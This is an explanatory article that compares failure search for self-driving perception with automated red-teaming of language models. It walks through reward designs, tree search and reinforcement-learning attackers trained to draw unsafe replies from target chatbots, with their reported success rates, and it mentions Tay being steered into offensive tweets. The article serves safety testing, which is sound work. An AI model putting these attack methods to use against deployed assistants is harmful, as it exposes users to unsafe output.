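# What failure search in driving perception teaches about automated red-teaming of language models

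## Two ways of searching for failures, and three questions a search can answer

Failure search looks for inputs that make an automated system fail, before its users encounter them. Engineers who build self-driving cars do this in simulation, where a program varies the rain, traffic or sensor noise until the car's perception system makes an error. Developers of language models do it in text, where a program, usually a second language model, writes messages until the first model produces something it should not. The two practices developed separately, one in control engineering and aviation and the other in work on chatbots, but the same small piece of mathematics describes both. It separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system can fail at all, how it is most likely to fail, and how often it will fail.

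### What driving perception does, and what road miles cannot find

Perception is the part of a self-driving car that works out what is around the car. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) tests a system that does this in three stages. Its input is a lidar point cloud, the set of points in space where the car's laser pulses bounced off something. A detector puts a box around each vehicle in the cloud. A tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next to give each vehicle a continuous history of position, velocity and orientation. A predictor then extends that history into a likely future path.

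Because each stage works from the output of the one before, a small early error can become a large one later. In one demonstration, the search program removed fifteen lidar points from the front of a vehicle. The detector still found the vehicle but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, so the predictor forecast that it would travel the opposite way. A test that checked only whether the detector found vehicles would have missed this error.

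The obvious way to look for such failures is to drive, but this takes a very large number of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that autonomous cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. For the test fleets of the time, that meant tens to hundreds of years. The low end of the range is easy to reproduce. If a car has a fatal crash with probability r on any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. When r is 1.09 per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives from the RAND work. Driving that far without a fatal crash would only give 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100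 million miles.

Fleets have grown a great deal since. By the company's September 2026 count, Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). They add about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), so the missing 4 million miles would take roughly a week. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

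So road miles can now help estimate how often one deployed fleet crashes, but they are much less useful to an engineer with a new version of the software. RAND's calculation assumes the same crash rate on every mile, and a substantial update may change that rate. Road tests also come in the last stages of design and carry the risk to life that testers want to avoid, as Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) points out. And an engineer can't learn from a crash rate, however accurate, which fifteen lidar points matter.

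### From human testers to trained attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it. At first, people did this by hand for language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort at the AI company Anthropic on models of 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack successfully. The other kinds tested showed no such trend.

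Human testers are expensive, and they miss things. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users steered into sending racist and sexually charged tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that one. The paper, published by DeepMind in February 2022, is the usual starting point for automated red-teaming. In its set-up, a red model writes a question x, the target model gives a reply y, and a classifier r(x, y) estimates whether the reply is harmful. The program keeps the questions whose replies the classifier flags.

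The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The red model was also Gopher, given a one-line prompt to list questions one might ask someone. Before any further training, it wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then trained the red model by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. The best red model trained this way drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions had become repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

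Later attackers keep the three parts but change what goes into them. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) does not assume that a suitable classifier already exists. It compares red-teaming without one to a search for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". Its method therefore starts by exploring what the target does, then defines what should count as harm, and only then trains the attacker.

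A current example is NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), whose method starts with a goal in plain words, such as getting the target to write malware. One language model turns the goal into a rubric, and another uses the rubric to score the target's replies. The attacker, a small model with 8 billion parameters, gets a low reward for output from which no attack can be extracted, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high one for an attack that works. After training on about 36,000 prompts, it outperformed the untrained version on both the training goals and new ones. This matters because language models now write code and operate tools, and older classifiers, designed for offensive or criminal content, are likely to do poorly at detecting a data leak.

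### The model that both practices share

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the mathematics for cars, aircraft and robots. A system under test operates in an environment, and a search program, called the adversary, may change certain things in that environment. Each change is a disturbance x, and a function f maps it to an outcome, f(x). A requirement ψ (psi) defines the set of acceptable outcomes, and a failure is any outcome outside that set, f(x) ∉ ψ. The system and the rest of the environment stay fixed, so the adversary can influence the outcome only through x.

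The remaining ingredient is p(x), the probability of the disturbance x in real operation. The searcher may pick any x, but each one still has a probability, which engineers take from data or expert judgement. None of this is specific to driving. The table compares the driving case of Delecki and colleagues with the chatbot case of Perez and colleagues.

| Part of the model | Driving perception | Language model |
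|---|---|---|
| System under test | Detector, tracker and predictor | Target chatbot |
| Environment | Recorded street scenes | The conversation |
| Disturbance x | Simulated rain, missing lidar points | A question from a user |
| Probability p(x) | How often such rain or noise occurs on the road | How often users ask such a question |
| Requirement ψ | Tracked position stays within 2 metres of the truth | No offensive reply |
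| Failure | A larger error, or a lost vehicle | A reply that the classifier flags |

The requirement must be that some bad event never happens. A single run can refute such a requirement, but no finite test can refute a requirement that something good eventually happens. Corso and colleagues leave requirements of the second kind to formal argument.

Both practices also treat the system as a black box. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) explain that in practice this means the tester can only pass in inputs and observe outputs. Corso and colleagues add that a system whose internals are visible still counts as a black box if it is too complex to reason about, which covers any large neural network, even when its owner is the tester. Perez and colleagues likewise assumed no access to the inside of the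 target or the classifier, so that their method would work with many of each. This assumption makes a search more general but its results less certain. White-box methods such as formal verification, which reason from a mathematical description of the system, can prove that no failure exists, but they scale badly. A black-box search that finds no failure makes the tester somewhat more confident that none exists, but doesn't prove it.

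### Three tasks, and a system with five inputs

Given this model, Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. The first is falsification, which means finding any disturbance at all that makes the system violate its requirement:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely-failure analysis keeps that condition and adds a preference. Among all the disturbances that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest probability:

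maximise p(x) over x, subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

The third task, failure probability estimation, returns a number instead of an input:

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ], where x follows p

The bracketed term is 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise, so its expectation E is the share of runs that fail when disturbances occur as often as they do in real operation.

A toy case shows how far apart the answers can lie. Suppose a system only ever meets five inputs.

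| Input | Probability in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | passes |
| B | 0.06 | passes |
| C | 0.03 | fails |
| D | 0.009 | fails |
| E | 0.001 | fails |

Falsification may return E, which occurs once in a thousand uses. It could also return C or D, because any failure completes the task. Most-likely-failure analysis returns C. The failure probability is 0.03 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.04, or one use in twenty-five.

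Repairing E lowers the failure probability from 0.04 to 0.039, while repairing C lowers it to 0.01. Completing the first two tasks helps only a little with the third. Someone who has found only C and knows its probability can conclude that the system fails at least 3% of the time, but not how much more often. Inference is easier in the other direction. Moss and colleagues note that a good estimate of the failure probability requires a picture of where all the failures lie, and anyone with that picture can identify both an example of a failure and the most likely one.

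The third task yields the other two, but some searches stop at the first, mostly because the third takes much more computation. Plain sampling from p takes a thousand draws on average to produce E once, and a mature aircraft or car fails far less often than this toy example. The usual remedy, importance sampling, draws from a different distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the difference, but the correction still requires knowing p. Moss and colleagues did this for a neural network that detects runways in camera images, to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. They had a model of how often each kind of test case occurs, and they could describe each case by two numbers, the angle of the glide slope and the distance to the runway, which is not possible for a chatbot's inputs.

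### Where falsification and adaptive stress testing came from

Control theorists were using the word "falsification" by the time of *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008). Much of the early work concerned hybrid systems, in which continuous motion switches between discrete modes, as in a car with an automatic gearbox. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) cites a random-sampling method that Truong Nghiem and colleagues published in 2010 and a successor from 2012. S-TaLiRo and Breach became the standard software tools. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) explains that both rely on a robustness value, a signed number that measures how far a run is from violating its requirement. The search lowers this number until it falls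 below zero.

The second task came from aviation. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning or tree search to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft, and looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The findings went to the team developing ACAS X. By 2018 researchers had applied the method to self-driving cars, and Delecki and colleagues later used it to test perception.

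*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the method, explains that falsification was not enough because in many domains a search can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any software to avoid the collision. A search free to choose any disturbance will find cases like this, which teach the engineer nothing about the software. Anthony Corso, the survey's first author, likewise told Stanford HAI that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation" that causes a crash. The method therefore gives weight to p(x), which pushes the search towards failures that somebody might meet.

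Driving engineers still use falsification. Of the nine available tools that the survey compared, seven did only falsification, one also offered most-likely-failure analysis, and one also offered probability estimates. The three tasks are now textbook material (*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, builds a course around the wider framework), but the software was slower to support all three.

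### Which task red-teaming performs

Most red-teaming papers perform the first task. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the field's basic method as generating attacks, running them against a target and having an evaluator decide which succeeded. The refinements they list make attacks succeed more often or differ more from one another. Their own reward depends on whether the attack is well formed and whether it works, not on how likely a user is to send it. In the toy system, an attacker with this reward gets as much for E as for C.

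Perez and colleagues came a little closer. They wanted well-formed questions, so that the failures would represent what users may encounter, and during reinforcement learning they penalised the red model for drifting too far from its starting distribution. But that distribution came from a language model they had already tuned on questions that drew offensive replies, and they added the penalty to stop the red model from repeating itself. A question can be natural English and still be one that nobody asks. The 3.7% they report is therefore the share of failures among questions that Gopher wrote, not a failure probability in the sense of the third task. They note that a clean result would be evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases".

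There is a decent case for stopping at falsification, because some chatbot users deliberately look for weak points, whereas rain falls independently of a car's weak points. Once one of those users finds input E and posts it online, its probability is no longer 0.001. For someone guarding against such users, finding any failure is useful. This argument does not cover ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, for whom the second and third tasks are relevant.

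Whether red-teamers could take on those tasks depends on several things that the driving model takes as given. Someone has to specify what the searcher may change, which is fairly clear for lidar points but much less clear for a model that reads web pages and calls tools. Someone also has to supply p(x) for an assistant that people use for many different purposes. A 2-metre tracking error can be measured, but a program has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and it can be wrong. Red-teamers would also need to know whether a model that fails in a test would fail in use, and whether 18,444 failures are all distinct or are a few dozen failures in different words.

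## Failure search as a sequence of decisions

In the system with five inputs, the searcher made one choice and saw one outcome. Real tests usually have many steps. Rain disturbs each lidar frame a little differently, and a tracker that can follow a vehicle through one bad frame may lose it after three. In a conversation, a message that gets a harmless reply may still make a later message more likely to get a harmful one. The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options per step, a twenty-step test has 10^20 versions. Researchers in both fields therefore let the searcher choose one step at a time and learn from what follows each choice.

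### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four main parts. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The action is what the decision-maker chooses. The transition is the rule, usually probabilistic, that produces the next state from the current state and action. The reward is the number the decision-maker receives after each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A conversation meets this assumption if the state includes the whole transcript.

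Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Engineers often use it to train a car to drive, but in failure search it trains the searcher. The car or chatbot stays fixed and forms part of the transition, because its reaction to the searcher's action helps determine the next state. If a chatbot refuses a message, the refusal becomes part of the state, and the searcher's policy can take it into account when choosing the next message.

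The choice of reward determines what kind of failure the searcher looks for. For adaptive stress testing of perception, Delecki and colleagues use three cases:

- 0 when the system fails, which ends the test
- log p(a) for each step along the way, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance a at that step
- −α, a large penalty, when the test ends without a failure

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. If three independent disturbances have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, they occur together with probability 0.01. The logarithms of the three probabilities, −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, add up to −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. So among runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total reward. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lee and colleagues do not, because the sum must count every step in full.

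The penalty α for ending safely has to be large. Suppose one run ends in failure and has a log-probability of −40, while a more likely run ends safely and has a log-probability of −12. If α is 10, the safe run scores −22, which is higher than the failure's −40. Raising α to 10,000 lowers the safe run's score to −10,012, so the failure scores higher. Once α is large enough, any failure scores higher than any safe run, and likelihood only determines how failures rank against each other.

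A flat penalty is the same however close the searcher came to a failure. Where they can, Lee and colleagues replace it with a miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without such a measure, the likelihood term may lead a searcher to take only likely actions and never reach a failure. They applied go-explore, an algorithm for problems in which rewards give little guidance, to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. Go-explore found failures without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

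Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems. The searcher runs two simulators in parallel and looks for the most likely run in which the new system fails and the old one doesn't. They used this to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X was due to replace. Engineers can use the same approach to check whether a software update has introduced faults.

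### How tree search chooses the rain

Delecki and colleagues solve their process with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of the choices it has tried. Each iteration runs one test from start to finish. While the test is in a state that the tree already contains, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average total reward that followed when the search chose action a in state s. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search chose a there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so the search doesn't abandon a branch after one unlucky run. When the test reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and completes the run with random actions. It then updates Q along the path. Over many iterations,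 the search spends most of its runs on the promising branches.

Rain can take practically unlimited forms, so a search that tried a new form on every visit to a state would never retry an old one and learn its value. A rule called progressive widening prevents this by adding new actions to a state only slowly as visits to it increase.

The searcher's action is to choose a random seed for the rain, rather than to place each drop. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator, so the same seed always produces the same rain. Lee and colleagues used seeds because their collision-avoidance software was a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They could not save and reload that state, but they could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. Seeds picked at random also produce disturbances in their natural proportions, so the search chooses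 among samples from the natural distribution.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) brought the method from aircraft to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, with less computation.

### Rain on recorded streets

Delecki and colleagues first tested their method on a single vehicle, where the only disturbance was the loss of lidar points from that vehicle. The search removed nothing until the third time step, then removed fifteen points at once, which turned the predicted path around. They compared this with a salience-based attack, which uses the detector's internal features to find and delete the points that matter most for recognising an object. That attack deleted 112 points, some at every step. The detector missed the vehicle entirely, so the system made no forecast of its path.

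The larger experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. A physics-based program added rain, which removes some points, shifts others and creates false reflections. The search could choose among rain rates of 20, 30 and 40 millimetres per hour in one set of runs and 5, 10 and 15 in another, with at most 2,000 iterations per scene. A run counted as a failure if the tracked position of a vehicle was off by more than 2 metres or the tracker lost it. It also counted if all of the predictor's five most confident paths ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Failures that occurred without rain did not count.

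| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points moved or removed in the whole cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience-based attack | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% |
| Tree search, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.10% |
| Tree search, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.00% |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.94% |
| Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.54% |

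In heavy rain, tree search found failures in twice as many scenes as random search with the same number of iterations. It also took longer, 90 minutes per scene instead of 60, so the gap would probably be a little smaller at equal computing time. The percentages in the second column are the shares of scenes in which a search found a failure, not the probability that the perception system fails in the rain.

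Delecki and colleagues say that their method finds failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines. Compared with the salience-based attack, this is true only inside the box around the affected vehicle. Over the whole point cloud, the rain disturbs about 37 times as many points as the attack, partly because rain falls everywhere and the attack could only change points on vehicles. The units in the third column also look doubtful. For a vehicle with a few hundred lidar points, 0.04% is less than one point, so the small figures may be fractions, which would make them about 4%. The salience-based attack would still remove the most.

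All the failures in the table were tracking failures, because once the tracker has lost a vehicle there is no prediction to check. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction errors, tree search in the lighter rain found failures in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%. The salience-based attack, which had found the most failures overall, found none, and its heavy deletions are unlikely to occur on a road. In one of the prediction failures, a car to the left was pulling away straight ahead, but in the simulated rain it seemed to be turning into the test car's lane, which might have made a real car brake hard for no reason.

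### The same reward applied to text

Two of the researchers behind the rain experiment later helped to bring adaptive stress testing to language models. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, trained an attacker to look for text that is both likely and harmful in its effects. The state is the conversation so far, the action is a passage that the attacker adds, and the transition is the target's continuation. The reward for each turn is

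R = w₁ · harm(reply) + w₂ · harm(passage and reply together) + w₃ · log p(passage) / length

The harm scores come from Llama Guard 3, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. The second score covers cases where the passage and the reply are harmless separately but harmful together. The last term is the passage's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), where p is the probability that the target model would have written the passage.

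This reward differs from the driving reward in two ways. First, harm and likelihood are now on one scale, so more of one can make up for less of the other. In the main experiment w₃ was 0.25, and the first harm term ranges from 0 to 1, so a fall of 4 in the average log-probability per token cancels the whole gain from turning a perfectly safe reply into a certainly unsafe one. The driving reward allows no such trade, because any failure scores higher than any safe run. Second, the log-probability is divided by length, so a long passage of text isn't penalised for being long. In the driving case, each extra step usually lowers the total, so the search favours short runs.

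Hardy and colleagues trained the attacker by preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. At each turn the attacker writes two passages, and the target continues both. The reward ranks the two results, and each result starts another pair, so the number of branches doubles at every turn for three turns. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the better passage in each pair and less likely to write the worse one. The improved attacker then produces new pairs.

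The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and each test began with a harmless conversation from Reddit. One baseline was a copy of Llama that Hardy and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset for testing toxic output. Another, AdvPrompter, trains an attacker on its own successful attacks. BAD is a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke unsafe replies.

| Source of the attacks | Unsafe replies | Mean log-perplexity |
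|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.667 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 7.4% | 3.527 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 4.415 |
| BAD | 3.0% | 4.275 |
| Untuned Llama | 2.6% | 3.067 |

Log-perplexity is the average log-probability per token with the sign reversed, so a lower value means more likely text. A typical token had a probability of about 1 in 21 at 3.067 and about 1 in 39 at 3.667.

In the abstract, Hardy and colleagues report a success rate 5.1 times higher, with inputs 2.1 times more likely, but the two ratios fit different baselines. The first is close to the ratio of ASTPrompter's success rate to the fine-tuned Llama's, which is 39.0 divided by 7.4, or 5.3. The second fits only the comparison with AdvPrompter, where a difference of 0.748 in log-perplexity makes each token about 2.1 times as likely. The fine-tuned Llama's prompts were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. ASTPrompter therefore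 drew about five times as many unsafe replies as the best baseline, with prompts that were nearly as likely.

As w₃ fell, the attacker drew more unsafe replies but wrote less likely text. Yet within each method, including the baselines, the more likely prompts tended to succeed more often. Some attacks are both likely and successful, but an attacker rewarded only for harm drifts away from them.

The 39% figure is weak evidence about chatbots that people use, because the target was a base model, with no training to act as an assistant or refuse requests. Hardy and colleagues leave models with that training to later work. The main results also come from a single training run. The mean harm score for the same pair of models was 0.425 in that run but 0.227 in the paper's transfer experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Finally, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the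 final measurement, so if the attacker learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the test would have counted those mistakes as successes.

### Conversations without a likelihood term

Most later work on multi-turn attacks keeps the decision process but leaves out p. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a harmful goal and up to five turns to reach it. The state contains the goal, the dialogue and the attacker's private reasoning, while the target sees only the dialogue. At each turn the attacker writes four candidate messages, and the target answers each one. The program drops branches that are badly formatted or off topic and keeps a limited number of the rest. A dialogue's reward is 1 if a classifier finds a harmful answer at any turn and 0 otherwise.

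Guo and colleagues trained this attacker against a 1-billion-parameter target and then tested it on twelve other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. It reached its goal in 81.5% of cases on average, about 44 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Unlike Hardy and colleagues, they measured success with a different judge from the one that supplied the reward. In smaller experiments, using the tree raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points compared with using separate dialogues. Success rose with conversation length up to five turns but fell slightly at seven, perhaps because a single reward at the end gives too little guidance about so many steps.

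Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier moves deserve credit for a later success. *MJ* (2026) addresses it by computing the learning signal separately for each turn, because some messages make immediate progress and others only prepare the context. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) splits the attacker into a high-level policy, which picks a strategy for the next turn, and a low-level policy, which writes the message token by token. With both levels trained, the attacker succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in 75.2% of cases, compared with 31.2% with only the low-level policy.

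Belaire and colleagues set the reward to the harm in the target's reply minus the harm in the attacker's own message. This favours messages that look innocent, which is the closest these methods come to preferring text that ordinary users would write. But an innocent message can still be very unusual, and Belaire and colleagues only report the perplexity of the attacks afterwards, without using it in training.

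Belaire and colleagues' experiments also show that success rates depend heavily on how the state is defined. Some earlier tests gave the target only the attacker's latest message, while the attacker saw the whole conversation. When they gave the target the full history, the success rate of an older method, WildTeaming, against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.0% to 10.3%, and that of their own method fell from 75.2% to 62.5%. Against GPT-5.4-mini, however, their method's success rate rose from 35.0% to 41.0%. Giving the target memory changes the transitions, so success rates with and without it measure different systems.

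Researchers have also applied tree search to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a two-level Monte Carlo tree search to find questions that a model answers wrongly. Like the driving search, it favours branches that tend to produce failures and branches it has explored little, but it does not account for how often people would ask each question.

A recent version of the approach separates the search from the estimate that guides it. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, define the value of a conversation as the harm so far visible plus what is likely to follow:

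V(s) = r(s) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

Here r(s) is a judge's score for the latest exchange, s′ is the conversation one exchange later, and γ, set to 0.9, makes later scores count for less. A harmless exchange can have a high value if harmful ones tend to follow it. Jao and Lampinen estimate V as a linear function of the target model's internal activations, so the method needs access to them.

They compared their search with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model plays the user and decides when to continue or go back. At each of twelve turns, their search tried two new messages in each of four conversations and kept the best four of the eight results. Across 18 behaviours and three sizes of the Gemma 3 model, this raised the highest judge score per audit by 0.22 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same number of tokens. More than half of the gain came from the search structure, since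 keeping four conversations at random instead of the best four still added 0.15 to 0.24. The measure suits a search for any failure at all, because it scores only the worst exchange in an audit.

Leaving out the likelihood term turns the task back into falsification. Usually, only a requirement that the text be well formed replaces it. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, expresses red-teaming as maximising harm and novelty while keeping gibberish below a set limit.

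Guo and colleagues do subtract a penalty when the attacker drifts too far from a reference model, as Perez and colleagues did earlier. This penalty could replace p(x) if the reference model wrote like ordinary users. But Guo and colleagues use the attacker after fine-tuning on 397 attack conversations as the reference, so the penalty keeps the attacker close to the style of other attacks.

Putting the likelihood term back would help a team concerned with ordinary users less than it might expect. The reason is easiest to see with lidar.

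### The most likely failure and the typical one

Suppose a vehicle returns 100 lidar points, and rain removes each of them independently with probability 0.1, the value that Delecki and colleagues used in their single-vehicle test. A particular pattern with n points missing has probability

0.1^n × 0.9^(100 − n)

Each additional missing point divides a pattern's probability by nine, so the most likely single pattern is the complete vehicle, with no points missing. Its log-probability is 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5, so it occurs about 3 times in 100,000 draws. A typical draw loses about ten points, and about 94% of draws lose between five and fifteen. Any particular pattern with ten missing points is 3.5 billion times less likely than the complete vehicle, but there are about 17 trillion such patterns, and together they account for 13% of draws.

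Suppose the perception system has two weaknesses. It fails if three particular points on the front of the vehicle are missing, and it fails if any fifteen or more are missing. The first condition holds in 0.1% of draws and the second in about 7.3%. Adaptive stress testing, if it works perfectly, returns the pattern in which only the three front points are missing, because that pattern has a probability of about 4 in 100 million, while the most likely pattern with fifteen missing points has a probability of about 10^−19. An engineer who makes the system robust to the loss of those three points prevents only about 1% of the failures.

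*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists as an advantage that no other failure is more likely than the one the method finds. This bounds the probability of each single run but not the sum of those probabilities, which in this example is more than a million times larger. Reliability engineers know the same problem from other systems with many random variables. Most of the failure probability in such systems comes from regions where each point is improbable but the volume is very large, as *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) explains, drawing on work by Katafygiotis and Zuev.

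The fifteen-point failure that Delecki and colleagues found is an example of this. If the vehicle had 100 points at each step, ordinary rain of this kind would have removed about ten in each of the first two steps, whereas in this failure it removed none. The result is still useful for diagnosis because it shows how small a change can reverse the predicted path, but it is less useful for showing what usually goes wrong in the rain.

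In practice, a limited search avoids part of the problem. The searcher picks seeds, so it only gets natural draws, and 2,000 independent draws would have only about a 5% chance of including the complete 100-point vehicle. The search returns the most likely failure among its draws, which may be fairly typical. A larger budget would bring the search closer to the true optimum and further from the typical case.

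Text behaves in the same way, even leaving aside whether perplexity measures realism. The untuned Llama's own passages had an average log-perplexity of 3.067, so its typical output is roughly at that level. Text with a much lower log-perplexity, such as one phrase repeated many times, is more probable word for word but less typical, and a large weight on likelihood pushes the attacker towards it. The probability of a single passage can also be extremely small. A passage of twenty tokens at ASTPrompter's average log-perplexity has a log-probability of about −73, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 10^32. Nobody will ever send exactly that message, but people may well send one of the countless others that have the same effect, so the combined probability of those messages is what matters to a developer.

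One remedy is to reward variety as well as likelihood. The drift penalty that Guo and colleagues use already does both. Its usual form, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's distribution π and a reference distribution p, splits into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ p) = E[ log p(x) ] + H(π)

The first term on the right is the likelihood term from adaptive stress testing. The second, H(π), is the entropy of the attacker's choices, which is high when they are spread widely. With only the likelihood term, the best policy is to repeat the single most likely failure. When the entropy term is included and the reward for failure is large compared with the penalty, the best policy produces failures in the proportions in which they occur under p. In the lidar example, it would mostly return vehicles with fifteen or more points missing. For a chatbot, it would return the failures that ordinary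 users run into, if p described what ordinary users write.

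## What the searcher may change: scene parameters, text and tool results

The search space is the set of disturbances that the search may try, and it has to be chosen before anyone can say how likely each disturbance is. A realistic search space contains only inputs that the system could meet in use. Driving engineers limit theirs with ranges for scene parameters, physical models of the sensors, and rules about how other road users behave. Physics doesn't limit what a message can contain, so red-teamers have had to find other limits.

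### Scenes with bounded parameters

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program that places twelve cars at random positions and angles, without limits, produces cars that face sideways or backwards and even overlap. An engineer learns nothing about driving from a detector that fails on such a scene.

Scenic is a programming language for specifying which driving scenes a searcher may generate. One line of code can place a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side, and another can keep its heading within 5 degrees of the road's direction. By default, objects must not overlap, must lie inside the mapped area and must be visible from the test car. Users can add other hard requirements, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks one. A program can also describe behaviour over time, such as a car that waits until the test car is within 15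 metres and then drives off. Each range is also a probability distribution, so a program can set how often something occurs as well as whether it may occur. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that Paracosm, another scenario language, has no probability distributions.

VerifAI is a search tool that can use a Scenic program as its search space. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added a search method that divides the range of each parameter into equal buckets. The method counts how often each bucket has led to a failure and gives a bonus to buckets it has rarely tried, much as the tree search for rain did with rarely tried actions. The division into buckets works only because every parameter has a lower and an upper limit.

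A search of this kind covers only the situations that somebody thought to describe. Indaheng, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation*, wrote 25 Scenic programs based on US crash statistics and recorded traffic. In five scenarios, they tested a model that predicts the paths of other vehicles. The share of sampled scenes that counted as failures ranged from 2.5%, where the oncoming vehicle kept a fairly straight course, to 51%, where it turned left across a junction while the test car turned right. An engineer who had written only the first of these two scenarios would have thought the model worked well.

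### Rain that follows physics

Scenic leaves the details of the sensor to a simulator. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) describes one for bad weather. The user supplies a rain rate in millimetres per hour and figures from the lidar's data sheet, such as maximum range. For each point in a clear-weather recording, the program calculates how much light would return through the rain and places large drops at random in the beam. If neither the object nor any drop returns enough light for the sensor to detect, the point disappears. If a drop returns more light than the object, the point moves to the drop and becomes a false reflection. Otherwise the point stays, with a small error in its distance.

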